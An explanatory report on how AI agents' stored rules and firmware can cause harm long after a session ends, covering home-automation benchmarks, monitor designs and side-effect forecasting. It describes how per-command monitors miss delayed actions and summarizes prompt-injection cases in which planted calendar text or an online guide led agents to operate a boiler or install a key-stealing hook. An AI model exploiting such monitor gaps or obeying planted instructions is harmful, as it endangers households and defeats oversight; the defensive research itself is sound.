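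Anti-rollback protection stops a device from running older firmware with known security holes. Each signed firmware image carries a security number, which the manufacturer raises when an update closes a serious hole. The device stores the lowest number it will accept, and the bootloader rejects any image with a lower one. Many chips store this minimum in fuses, because an attacker who could rewrite ordinary flash memory could lower a minimum stored there. Fuses are components that the chip can change electrically from 0 to 1 but never back. The minimum is the number of fuses set to 1, so a chip with 32 fuses for this purpose can raise it at most 32 times.

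Suppose version 8 also contains a battery fault that takes two weeks to appear. On the first day the lock starts normally, and the bootloader blows a fuse to raise the minimum security number from 2 to 3. On day 14 the battery runs down. Version 7 has security number 2, so the bootloader rejects it, even if a complete copy is still in the lock's second memory slot. Automatically returning to version 7 after a failed first start doesn't help either, because the first start succeeded.

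The manufacturer can still repair the lock by fixing the vulnerability in version 7's code and signing the result with security number 3. The owner and the agent cannot do this because they don't have the signing key. The repair also works only if the lock can still receive an update, and the LockState locks could not. Manufacturers could wait to blow the fuse until the new version has run for a month, but attackers could reinstall the vulnerable version during that month.

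Not all devices have this protection. The published accounts of the Nest and LockState failures do not mention it, so it is unclear whether the protection affected either repair.

### Firmware that AI agents write

The simplest firmware task for an agent is installing a manufacturer's update, but in research projects agents now write firmware too. *LoopHIL* (2026), which gives agents access to real radio hardware, notes that recent agents independently compile firmware, install it on a circuit board and read the board's output.

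The largest of these tests, *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave eight language models 598 programming tasks for small devices with sensors, displays, motors and wireless links, and ran their programs on emulated chips. When the agents could only compile their code, 99.7 percent of the programs compiled, but 19.9 percent of those failed when they ran. When the agents could also change sensor readings and press virtual buttons, the overall pass rate rose to 89.1 percent, and the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 98.2 percent. The researchers installed 60 of the programs on physical boards, and 59 behaved as they had in the emulator.

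One example resembles a dormant fault. A program was supposed to switch a light sensor between measuring ordinary and ultraviolet light, but the agent had set the wrong control bit, so the ultraviolet reading was always zero. Zero is a plausible reading indoors, and an agent that only watched the output accepted it. The error showed up when the agent simulated ultraviolet light. In a real product, it might have gone unnoticed until somebody took the device outside.

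Agents still made some of these errors with better tools. Zhao and colleagues examined 501 attempts that failed even though the agent had full access to the emulator. In 43.1 percent of them, the agent overlooked a fault visible in its own test output, and in 34.9 percent it tested only normal inputs and so missed the case that failed.

*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks closer to home heating. In one, the agent had to program a heater to switch on below 47 °C and off above 52 °C, never let the temperature exceed 56 °C, and switch off if the sensor stopped reporting. When agents wrote their own tests, gpt-5.4 passed 14 of 15 attempts across five tasks, and the smaller gpt-5.4-mini passed 8. The researchers warn that incomplete tests can give false reassurance. In a similar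 task with a water pump, an agent could test both switching points but miss the required response to lost sensor data. In a home, such a mistake might go unnoticed until the sensor failed, perhaps a year after installation.

These experiments provide little evidence about faults that build up slowly. In Zhao and colleagues' example of a grading test, the last check comes 2.5 seconds after the program starts. The memory leak described earlier would lose at most a few bytes in that time. Security tests may catch some of these faults sooner. *Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching* (2025) describes a system in which agents repeatedly test and correct generated firmware, focusing on memory safety, timing and tasks that run at the same time.

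None of these four papers documents agent-written firmware that worked at first and failed weeks later, and their experiments were not designed to find such a case. The papers also do not cover agents that change the settings of routers or building controllers. Failures outside the laboratory could easily go unrecorded. For example, a hobbyist whose agent-written sensor program froze after 50 days would probably just restart it.

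## How often do AI agents get schedules and automations wrong?

Agents in the firmware experiments could run their programs and watch the result, but an agent that saves a schedule at noon for 10 p.m. cannot, because its session ends hours before the schedule runs. Researchers have measured how often such schedules go wrong, but almost entirely in simulated homes. None of the studies below counts errors in rules that agents have saved in real households.

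### Scheduling in a simulated home

*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a home whose clock can jump ahead to the moment a schedule fires, because testing schedules in real time would take far too long. Its 17 types of device follow Matter, an industry standard for how smart home devices communicate and operate. The simulator recalculates temperature, humidity, brightness and air quality for every tenth of a second, and the same actions always produce the same result.

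In each of the benchmark's 600 episodes, an agent receives a single request in a home with a known starting state. Half the requests are feasible, and the rest contain an obstacle, such as a nonexistent device or two contradictory times.

Scheduling requests come in three forms. Some are for a set time, such as turning off the lights in ten minutes. Some depend on an event, such as the end of a washing cycle. Others coordinate two or more appliances, such as making the dishwasher and washing machine finish at the same time. The agent gives the scheduling tool a start time and an ordered list of commands. The simulator then moves its clock forward and checks whether the devices are in the right state.

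The table shows the percentage of feasible tasks that four of the 18 models completed.

| Model | Direct control | Set time | After an event | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86 | 60 | 72 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76 | 44 | 60 | 46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 50 | 46 | 34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88 | 22 | 18 | 32 |

These models are from 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the gap between the first column and the others is still informative. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest direct-control score of all 18 models but failed more than two thirds of the scheduling tasks in every category.

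Each score comes from 50 episodes, so a result of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The differences between the three kinds of scheduling could therefore be partly due to chance. The overall gap between direct control and scheduling is less likely to be due to chance, since GPT-5.1 completed 43 of 50 direct-control tasks but only 94 of 150 scheduling tasks. It also took about two minutes on a typical scheduling task, while GPT-4.1 took less than 30 seconds.

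Some of the impossible requests tested whether an agent would save a schedule it should have questioned. For example, a user says it is six o'clock, when it is not, and asks for the kitchen light to come on five minutes later, at 6:05. The agent should point out the contradiction and wait for an answer. GPT-5.1 handled all 50 of these requests correctly, and GPT-4.1 handled six. In 40 of its 44 failures, GPT-4.1 missed the contradiction and treated the request as valid. In a real home, that could leave a schedule that runs at a time the user didn't intend.

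### Why scheduling was harder

Seo and colleagues classified GPT-4.1's 85 failures on feasible scheduling tasks and found that only 21 involved miscalculated times. In 34, the model chose the wrong device or command or left out a necessary step. Another 16 came from incomplete or badly ordered plans.

GPT-4.1 also made device errors in direct control, but there it could detect them. If an agent tries to set the fan speed of an air purifier that is off, the tool returns an error, and the agent can turn the purifier on and try again. In more than 40 percent of the successful direct-control episodes, the agent recovered from an invalid command.

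The scheduling tool gives no such help. If the agent schedules the same fan command for ten o'clock, the tool confirms that it has registered the workflow, meaning the list of scheduled commands. The command fails at ten, and the simulator never reports the failure to the agent. The researchers designed the tool this way because devices in a real home can change before a scheduled command runs, so an earlier check may no longer hold.

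The agents' instructions warned that a success message did not guarantee that the scheduled steps would work, and required them to verify every device and parameter first. Likewise, if the agent handling the October heating request had picked the guest-room thermostat by mistake, the rule engine would still have confirmed that it had saved the rule.

### What happened when agents got feedback

Two experiments gave GPT-4.1 another chance at the 85 tasks it had failed. In the first, the simulator prompted the agent to review what it had scheduled every five minutes, up to and including the time the schedule was due to run. The agent could list its schedules, inspect the home and cancel anything that looked wrong. After the schedule ran, the simulator told the agent to check the home again but didn't say whether the schedule had worked.

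This rescued 2 of the 25 set-time failures, 5 of the 27 event-driven ones (18.5 percent) and none of the 33 coordinated ones.

In the second experiment, a simulated user told the agent when a scheduled action was due that the device was not in the expected state, and the agent tried again. The recovery rate rose to 60 percent for tasks scheduled for set times, 56 percent for tasks triggered by events and 67 percent for coordinated tasks. GPT-4.1 could often repair a schedule once told it had failed, but it rarely found the failure by inspecting the home.

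Some of the improvement may come just from another attempt, since a model that fails a task once may pass it the next time. The notice also requires software that has an exact record of the state the user wanted, so the researchers treat these figures as an upper limit. The notice would not help with the heating rule, because when that rule runs, the thermostat is off, as the rule specifies, and there is no failure to report.

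Other remedies made less difference. A framework with structured planning and memory improved GPT-4.1's results on event-driven and coordinated tasks but worsened them on set-time tasks. The researchers also trained two smaller models on 204 successful runs by GPT-5.1. The larger, Qwen3-32B, then completed four more set-time tasks out of 50 and three more event-driven ones, but two fewer coordinated ones. Seo and colleagues conclude that imitating successful runs is not enough, and suggest that agents either test schedules in simulation before saving them or learn by trial and error.

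*HomeFlow* (2026) tested trial-and-error training on other household tasks. A small model's completion rate rose from 32 percent to 87 percent after it trained on examples and then practiced in a simulator. GPT-5.5 completed 86 percent. The five types of task include vague requests and remembered preferences but no schedules or automations, so it is unclear whether the method would close the scheduling gap.

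### Newer models and lasting rules

SimuHome's schedules each run once. *SMH-Bench* (2026), published in June by researchers at the appliance maker Midea and four universities, is closer to the heating example because it also includes rules that run when something happens. One request is to turn off the combined fan and light in the foyer and set the living-room smart screen's volume to 30 whenever the kitchen has had no movement for fifteen minutes. Of the benchmark's 1,100 tasks, 150 require a rule triggered by a time, a device's state or both.

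The researchers tested 13 models. The table gives success rates, in percent, for agents that had to use tools to look up devices and create the rules. The last two columns split the results for rules by home size. The small homes have five or six devices on average, and the large one has 135 devices in 31 rooms.

| Model | Single commands | Schedules and rules | Rules, small home | Rules, large home |
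|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88 | 69 | 72 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93 | 69 | 72 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 64 | 69 | 57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94 | 49 | 56 | 37 |

Even the best of these agents failed almost a third of the tasks involving rules. In the large home, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 still carried out at least 90 percent of single commands, but their results on rules dropped. Those rule results are rough because they come from only 30 tasks per model.

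Using tools sometimes lowered the models' scores. When the models instead received a full description of the home and answered once, GPT-5.4's score on rules rose from 49 to 65 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 71 percent, the highest score in the study. The researchers attribute the lower scores with tools to errors that build up over several steps, since an agent that misreads one device early may base the rest of the rule on that mistake.

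An agent can fail a task without saving a bad rule. In one case, a user wanted the stair and corridor lights to come on at half brightness whenever sensors detected a person. The agent inspected the sensors, asked the user about some that seemed unavailable, and stopped without creating anything. GPT-5.4 had 44 errors in which the trigger conditions were missing altogether and 18 in which they failed the check. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 6 and 15.

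The distinction matters for delayed harm because the user will probably notice a missing rule the first evening, when the lights stay off, whereas a rule with the wrong condition can keep firing for months. GPT-5.4's low score therefore probably exaggerates how often it would leave a faulty rule behind.

*OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) later used SimuHome's simulator to test models that can process images and sound. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 81 percent of the requests that named the device aloud, and people completed 82 percent. Both figures are averages over questions, direct control, scheduling and indirect requests, so they don't measure scheduling alone. The human result suggests that some of the failures in such tests come from the difficulty of the tasks rather than a weakness peculiar to AI agents.

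An agent may also have to repair an automation that has already failed. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, tested this with six models and tools for Home Assistant. Their 25 test cases included power cuts, automations that stopped halfway and updates that needed rolling back. The researchers scored each agent's commands against a list of expected ones using F1, which falls when an agent issues wrong commands or leaves out right ones. Scores ranged from 33 to 49 percent, whereas the best result on ordinary requests involving several devices was 90 percent.

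The repair scores have margins of error of 5 to 10 points, and most differences between models fall within them. The models tested were fairly cheap or old, such as GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1. An agent could also lose points for a workable repair that wasn't on the list. Still, the study suggests that calling the agent back is an unreliable way to fix an automation that has partly run.

Evidence for larger buildings is thinner. *SmartIntent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a building automation system in which a language model can pass lasting rules to a rule engine. Ordinary software checks that a device exists and supports the requested action and values before a command reaches it. The researchers tested the system on a local network of computers with simulated household devices, using two sets of 50 requests. These included direct commands, questions and ambiguous instructions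 but no scheduling, so the tests give no error rate for stored rules.

The two benchmarks with separate scheduling scores predate the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Those models probably do better, but how much better is unknown.

### What the tests leave out

Rules can stay in a home for years, but the tests cover much shorter periods. In Seo and colleagues' published examples, the scheduled actions are 8 to 100 minutes away. When asked to do something "when the dishwasher finishes", an agent reads the remaining time and schedules the action for the time the cycle should end. If somebody paused the dishwasher, the action would still happen at the original time, but nobody in the simulated home pauses it.

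The simulated temperatures would not reveal the January problem either. By default, an unheated room drifts back to a fixed baseline that does not change with the weather. Its time constant is about 83 minutes, compared with 40 hours for the house in the heating example. The researchers describe the model as simplified for evaluating agents, not as an accurate physical simulation.

Real homes also contain older rules that can interfere with a new one. SMH-Bench represents a home only as a set of rooms and devices, so an agent can get full marks without checking for existing rules.

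Residents other than the speaker hardly appear in these tests. Jung and colleagues come closest, with requests such as turning off the air conditioner in "my room", which require the agent to recognize who is speaking. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 57 percent of these, compared with 80 percent for people. A mistake of this kind in a schedule could heat the wrong bedroom every night. But the test checks only whether the speaker got what they asked for, so it would miss effects on others, such as a grandmother left in a cold house by someone else's rule.

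Finally, the benchmarks count failures but don't measure how much harm they would do. In one group of SimuHome tasks, GPT-4.1 often set lights to fade to the new brightness over two or three seconds. The simulator checked immediately and marked these attempts as failures, although the delay would have harmed no one. When the researchers allowed three more seconds, the model's score on that group rose from 44 to 62 percent.

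The heating rule would have the opposite result. SMH-Bench checks whether a rule's trigger and action match a reference answer based on the user's request, and "off after two hours with nobody home" would match. If a more careful agent allowed the rule to switch the heating off only while the hallway is above 12 °C, SMH-Bench would probably mark this safer rule as wrong, because a rule must trigger under exactly the same device states as the reference.

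## Why do monitors that check one command at a time miss delayed effects?

In the benchmarks, agents made more mistakes with stored rules than with direct commands. A monitor, which is a program that inspects an agent's actions and can allow, block or report them, might catch some of these mistakes before they cause harm. Many monitors check each tool call just before it runs. This works well for one-shot commands, whose effects usually follow immediately, but badly for the heating rule, which does no damage until January.

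Researchers designed most of the monitors below for AI agents and tested them on programming, office work, shopping, driving and robot tasks. None of those tests includes a home where a stored rule runs after the agent's session ends, so the conclusions about the heating rule come from the monitors' designs, not from experiments.

### What a single-command monitor checks

At time t, the home is in state s_t and the agent proposes an action a_t. The monitor computes

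M(s_t, a_t) = allow or block

The answer depends on the present state and the proposed action. Nothing in the formula refers to a time after t.

AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a language for writing such checks. Each rule has a triggering event, a set of conditions and one or more responses. In one example, the event is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action or have the model reconsider. When the event is an action, the conditions need only the current state and that action. They can also use the user's request and the agent's earlier steps, but not anything that happens later.

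In one test, an agent controlling a robot arm was told to do hazardous things, such as fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. An AgentSpec rule blocked pouring unless the target was on a list of things that can safely get wet, such as houseplants. Without any rules, the agent completed between 0 and 79 percent of the hazardous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With the rules, it completed none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 59 to 54 percent. The monitor could prevent this damage because the mug, the water and the laptop were all part of the current state when the agent was about to pour.

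A similar rule could protect a home from a direct command. If the agent tried to switch off the heating in freezing weather, the monitor would ask the user first.

### Four gaps

Suppose that check is running in October, when the agent sets up the heating rule.

| Time | What happens | Does it pass the monitor? |
|---|---|---|
| October | The agent calls the tool that saves the rule | Yes |
| A Friday in January, 6 p.m. | The last person leaves | No |
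| The same Friday, 8 p.m. | The rule engine sends "off" to the thermostat | No |
| Sunday, about 4 p.m. | The house reaches 0 °C | No |

The agent's tool call in October only saves an automation as text, with the word "off" somewhere in it. The check is triggered only by a command to switch the thermostat off, so it never runs. The monitor's author could add a check for saved rules, but that check would have to interpret a small program with its own triggers and conditions. A ban on all saved rules would be easier to write but would also block the useful ones. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write monitor rules, it responded to a vague instruction about pouring liquids by banning all pouring, including watering the plants.

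Interpreting the text correctly would still not be enough, because the danger depends on the state at firing time. The monitor has October's temperatures, and the pipes freeze in January's. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, put this limit in general terms. Let H and H′ be two histories, one harmful and one harmless, and let π_M(H) be the part of H that monitor M can observe. If

π_M(H) = π_M(H′)

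then M cannot reliably decide which of the two to allow. The same October conversation can precede a mild winter or a hard one, and the monitor has to give the same answer in both cases.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this limit on business tasks, using 38 pairs of runs. A reviewer received identical information beforehand about both runs in a pair, but one run had a hidden harmful side effect. The reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, held back 30 pairs and let 8 through, so it stopped 30 harmless runs along with 30 harmful ones. A more cautious reviewer would stop more harmful runs, but also more harmless ones.

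The later command also bypasses the monitor, which sits between the language model and its tools. The January command goes from the rule engine to the thermostat, when there is no session or tool call to check. A firmware change may take effect later without any command, as when the Nest batteries ran down.

Finally, the platform may log the delayed action under its own name rather than the agent's. Someone investigating the frozen pipes might find an entry showing that the hub, or an automation called "Away heating", switched the thermostat off at 8 p.m. The agent's own log, if it still exists, shows that it saved the rule successfully in October. Platforms vary in what they record, but unless the platform also stores who wrote each rule, nothing connects the two entries.

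### Which policies a monitor can enforce

Monitors that check one command at a time don't meet a requirement that Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They applied it to recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. It also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They advised skepticism about systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

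The January command reaches the thermostat without passing through the monitor, its original source is unclear, and its only approval is three months old. Even if the user had withdrawn the agent's access in November, the rule would still run unless the platform rechecked the agent's authority each time.

Complete mediation gives a monitor the chance to check every action, but some policies remain out of reach even then. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out a limit for monitors that follow a system step by step and halt it when it is about to break a policy. Write A(σ) if the run σ, a sequence of steps, is acceptable. The policy must judge each run by itself, without comparing it to other possible runs. It must also meet two conditions:

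- If ¬A(τ), then ¬A(τσ) for every continuation σ. Once a run has become unacceptable, nothing that follows can repair it.
- If ¬A(σ), then ¬A(σ[..i]) for some i, where σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ. Every unacceptable run becomes unacceptable after a finite number of steps.

Policies of this kind are called safety properties. Schneider gives the example of a program that must not send messages after it has read a file. A monitor can enforce this by halting the program when it tries to send a message after the read. He also mentions the policy that a customer who pays for a service must receive it. This is not a safety property, because a run that stops after the payment is unacceptable but becomes acceptable if the seller then delivers. A monitor that can only halt the system could enforce this policy only by blocking the payment.

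"The house must never fall below 5 °C" is a safety property, because warming the house later does not undo the violation. But Schneider's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a monitor to enforce a property, and a monitor cannot enforce this one by halting the agent if the house is already cooling.

In 2012, Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, explained this kind of case by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe, such as the passing of time. They compare two policies:

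- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. A monitor can enforce this by refusing logins.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. A monitor cannot enforce this by halting the system. After three units without a delivery the run is still acceptable, so the monitor has no reason to step in, and it cannot stop the clock from reaching the fourth.

A monitor can't stop the temperature from falling, just as it can't stop the clock. If it intercepts every command to the thermostat, it can enforce "never switch the heating off while it is freezing outside" by refusing the command to switch it off. But it can't enforce "the heating must start within an hour of the hallway reaching 8 °C" this way, because refusing commands doesn't start the heating.

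A monitor in the October session could refuse to save the rule, but it would need to work out what the rule might do later. Forecasting a rule's effects before saving it is a different technique from the monitoring covered by Schneider's result, which excludes monitors that use information about future steps. Without a forecast, the monitor can apply a stricter policy than necessary. Schneider points out that this also enforces the original policy but forbids harmless runs. Banning rules that switch off the heating would protect the pipes, but the user would keep heating an empty house.

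Later researchers studied monitors that can also suppress an action or insert one of their own. In the payment example, such a monitor could hold the customer's money until the seller delivers and then release it. These monitors can enforce strictly more policies than those that only halt a system. In a home, one could turn the heating on when a hallway is cold.

### Rules about the order of actions

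Developers can extend a single-command monitor by having it check each action together with the earlier ones. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Agent-C that does this. A developer can require, for example, that a customer service agent confirm a user's identity before it opens an order. Agent-C translates the requirement and the history of tool calls into a logical formula, and a solver tests whether the proposed call would satisfy the requirement. If it would not, the model has to generate a different call.

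With Agent-C, the agents followed the policies 100 percent of the time on retail and airline tasks. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them 77.4 percent of the time and GPT-5 83.7 percent. Both models also completed slightly more tasks with Agent-C. Agents using open-weight models followed the policies an average of 82 percent of the time with AgentSpec and 100 percent with Agent-C.

Agent-C can also require one call to follow another before the session ends. A developer could use this to require any agent that saves a rule for switching the heating off to also save one for switching it on in the cold. This would probably protect the pipes in many homes, but someone has to think of the requirement first, and the second rule has to work. The frost rule described earlier would not work, because its condition fails once the first rule has switched the thermostat off. The house would still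 freeze even if Agent-C confirmed that the agent had saved both rules.

In Agent-C's formal model, the state of the tools changes only when one of the agent's calls runs, and the model defines no steps after the session ends. The guarantee therefore covers the agent's calls in October but not the rule engine's command in January.

### Checks on what the agent stored

A tool call can cause changes that its text doesn't show. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent marks an invoice as paid, and the database automatically adds a notification that nobody approved. Their system, EffectMatch, compares the actual changes with the approved ones. Where the database allows it, EffectMatch makes the changes provisionally and saves them only if its record of them is complete and matches the approved changes exactly. Otherwise it discards them and blocks any later steps that depend on them.

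The researchers tested EffectMatch three times on each of 206 business tasks. It saved the results of all 618 normal runs. When the researchers left out or repeated a step, it saved none of the incorrect results. Without EffectMatch, 354 of the 618 runs with a missing step left incorrect data. For these tasks, the approved changes came from earlier error-free runs, which an ordinary user would not have. In a stricter test on 12 tasks, the researchers derived the approved changes from the request, the starting data and business rules. EffectMatch rejected all 117 incorrect outcomes in that test.

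In a comparison with EffectMatch on three database tasks, an AgentSpec rule blocked all nine unapproved changes that were visible in the agent's command. It missed all 27 incorrect results that arose inside the database, which EffectMatch caught.

The test most similar to a home involved reminders. In 12 runs, an unrequested reminder passed all of the benchmark's own checks because the requested result was also present. EffectMatch rejected all 12 runs. It might also catch an extra schedule, or a heating rule that controls the guest room when the user had approved one for the whole house.

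It would not catch the heating rule in the example, because the agent saved exactly the rule that the user approved. The temperature limit is missing from both A and E, so they match.

EffectMatch can connect a delayed step to the original approval, but only if the step is registered in advance and carries a matching identifier. A home's rule engine would have to supply that identifier each time a rule fires. EffectMatch also has limited control over some outside services, where it can detect an unapproved change only afterwards and cannot undo it. This could easily be true of a rule saved in a manufacturer's cloud.

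### Holding an action back

Some harmful actions look ordinary until someone traces where the instruction came from. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that text planted in an email or calendar invitation could later make Google's Gemini assistant operate a home's windows or boiler when the user had only asked about messages or appointments. Google responded with several defenses, including asking users to confirm sensitive actions more often and improving its detection of planted instructions.

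*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) describes a monitor that tracks the sources of the information behind an action. The agent runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps it apart from other systems, and Kairos checks every file change and network request that leaves the virtual machine. Kairos can release, refuse or defer an action. If it defers the action, the agent continues with a provisional copy of the files or a stand-in reply, and a second language model or a person makes the decision later, when more evidence is available.

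The main example given for Kairos resembles a harmful automation. An online guide leads a programming agent to install a hook, a stored instruction that runs whenever someone records a new version of the code. Kairos cannot determine whether the hook is safe, so it holds the change. The agent carries on and records a new version, which runs the hook. Kairos blocks the hook's attempt to send the user's private key to a stranger, and the second model then discards the hook. Kairos therefore judges a stored instruction by what it does when it runs, which none of the other designs for agents does.

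On AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0 to 2.7 percent. With no attack present, agents completed 85.1 percent of the tasks with Kairos and 82.7 percent without it. When the researchers had the monitor refuse every uncertain action instead of deferring it, task completion fell to 42.7 percent. Attacks that adapted to the defense succeeded 8.8 percent of the time on a related benchmark. These benchmarks simulate their tools, so the attack results do not come from agents running inside the virtual machine.

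The method works on the hook because the hook fires during the task. Kairos has to release or refuse every action it holds by the time the task ends, so it could not hold the heating rule until January. Doing so would also leave the user without a heating rule in the meantime. Long delays would interfere with other work too. On open-ended tasks under attack, agents that continued past one held action kept 90 percent of their usefulness, compared with 62 percent for those that continued past two or more.

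Kairos might not defer the heating rule, since the instruction comes from the user, who would normally count as trusted under its policy. Once the hub has the rule, the hub's own commands never cross the boundary of the agent's virtual machine.

Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, also holds outgoing actions until it has checked the whole task. In their tests, it stopped all 45 risky workflows before they had an effect, while checks modeled on existing defenses stopped 14. Like Kairos, it decides within the task.

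### Checks at the rule engine or the device

A check at the rule engine or the device can still run in January. IoTGuard, a research system from 2019, works this way. A monitor placed there receives the "off" command itself, along with the temperatures when the rule fires, whether a person or an agent wrote the rule.

A single-command check can miss a delayed effect even when it runs in the right place at firing time. When the rule fires at eight on Friday evening, the house is still at 20 °C, so a check that blocks "off" only in a cold house would allow the command. The house does not reach freezing point until Sunday, and there may be no other command to check before then. To catch the problem on Friday, the monitor would have to consider the outdoor temperature and the possibility of a long absence.

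A monitor that keeps running can wait until the hallway falls to 8 °C and then set the thermostat to heat to 12 °C. This kind of monitor inserts an action, as ordinary frost protection does in a thermostat. AgentSpec's language could express such a rule, because a change of state can trigger a prepared action. In Wang and colleagues' driving tests, a vehicle less than 10 meters ahead triggered new settings for following, yielding and overtaking. The car's software runs for the whole journey, but for agents that call tools, AgentSpec runs inside the agent's own loop, which stops when the session ends. The frost rule would therefore have to run on the hub or the thermostat.

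The hub can also miss commands, because many smart homes use more than one platform and a thermostat may take commands from a second hub or its manufacturer's cloud. The thermostat receives all of these commands, so it is the best place to enforce a minimum temperature. But it may have no record of who is at home, what the user asked for or which agent wrote the rule. It also depends on its own firmware and power supply, which failed in the Nest case.

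Schneider showed that several halting monitors used together enforce all of their policies, so a household can combine checks. One check on the agent's tool calls could stop it from choosing the wrong thermostat, while another at the device refuses dangerous commands. Schneider's result does not automatically extend to monitors that insert commands. For example, a frost monitor that turns the heating on could interfere with other automations, just as an ordinary rule can.

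## Can later effects be predicted before a rule is saved?

To stop the heating rule in October, a monitor would have to forecast what the rule will do in January. AI safety researchers have a general method for such forecasts, and home automation researchers have several specialized ones. None of the studies below tested a method on rules that an AI agent had saved in a real home.

### Comparing two futures

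AI safety researchers use the term side effects for unwanted changes that an agent causes while doing its task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, study agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. They subtract a penalty for side effects from that reward:

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the task reward, d measures how far the actual state s is from a baseline state s′, and β sets the penalty's weight.

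If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent every change, including changes that people want. In one test, an agent with this baseline takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt that is carrying it to a hungry customer. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent with the task of rescuing a vase from the belt collects its reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. A third baseline is meant to avoid both problems by comparing the actual state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

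That comparison misses delayed effects if it is made just after the action. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact, so there is nothing to penalize. When the vase later falls and breaks, it also breaks in the baseline, because it was already on the belt before the agent's latest step. Similarly, the house is equally warm whether or not the agent has just saved the heating rule, and by January the rule is part of the baseline.

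Krakovna and colleagues' solution is an inaction rollout, which simulates what happens from a given state if the agent does nothing more. They run one rollout from the actual state and one from the baseline. If I^k(s) is the state k steps after s, the value of a rollout is

RV_x(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^k V_x(I^k(s)), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

V_x(s) is the value of a state by some standard x, such as how easily the agent could still reach a particular situation from there. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight. The penalty adds up the differences between the two rollouts:

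d(s_t; s′_t) = Σ w_x f(RV_x(s′_t) − RV_x(s_t)), summed over all x

The weights w_x and the function f determine which differences count. In the researchers' own measure, f includes only losses, meaning situations that have become harder to reach.

If the vase breaks two steps after the action and γ is 0.9, the steps from the break onwards carry 0.9², or 81 percent, of the total weight. In general, the steps from k onwards carry γ^k of the weight, so permanent damage counts for less the later it happens.

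Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this is simpler to compute but misses anything that happens after that step. If the comparison comes one step after the action, the vase is still intact. Turner and colleagues report in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) that the length of the rollout did not affect their results as long as it allowed for relevant interaction with the environment. That condition is much easier to meet in a small test world than in a house, where a rule may do no harm for three months.

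### When the agent has more to do

Even if the agent does nothing more, the rule engine continues to run the heating rule, people come and go, and the weather changes, so the rollout needs a model of all three.

Even with a perfect model, an inaction rollout can misjudge a plan with several steps because it leaves out the agent's later actions. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent that jumps and, in the rollout, cannot prepare to land. Suppose an agent intends to save two rules, one that switches the heating off and one that switches it on whenever the hallway falls below 8 °C. When only the first rule has been saved, a rollout through a cold January ends in frozen pipes, although the second rule would have prevented them.

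The penalty may also give the agent no reason to save the second rule. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go to the shops. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it, so the penalty gives it no reason to close the door.

They suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next under its current policy, instead of simulating inaction. The forecast would then include the second heating rule, but it would be wrong if the session crashed between the two tool calls. An agent could avoid this by submitting both rules as one change, which the platform saves completely or not at all. The checker would then simulate both rules together.

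### How far ahead to look

A forecast also needs a horizon, the point at which it stops. The table uses the earlier cooling formula, with the same 40-hour time constant, starting when the rule switches the heating off.

| Hours without heating | October, 10 °C outside | January, −10 °C outside |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 17.4 °C | 12.2 °C |
| 24 | 15.5 °C | 6.5 °C |
| 48 | 13.0 °C | −1.0 °C |
| 72 | 11.7 °C | −5.0 °C |

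Suppose the checker rejects any rule that lets the house fall below 5 °C. With October weather, it accepts the heating rule at every forecast horizon. With January weather, it accepts the rule at a 24-hour horizon but rejects it at 48 hours, because the house falls below 5 °C after about 28 hours.

Discounting replaces the sharp cutoff with a gradual one, but somebody still has to choose γ. Suppose each step is an hour and the pipes are permanently damaged 44 hours after the heating goes off. The next table shows the share of the total weight that falls after the damage. In the last column, the agent saves the rule 90 days before the damage.

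| γ per hour | Forecast starts when the rule fires | Forecast starts when the agent saves the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 64% | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 96% | 12% |
| 0.9999 | over 99% | 81% |

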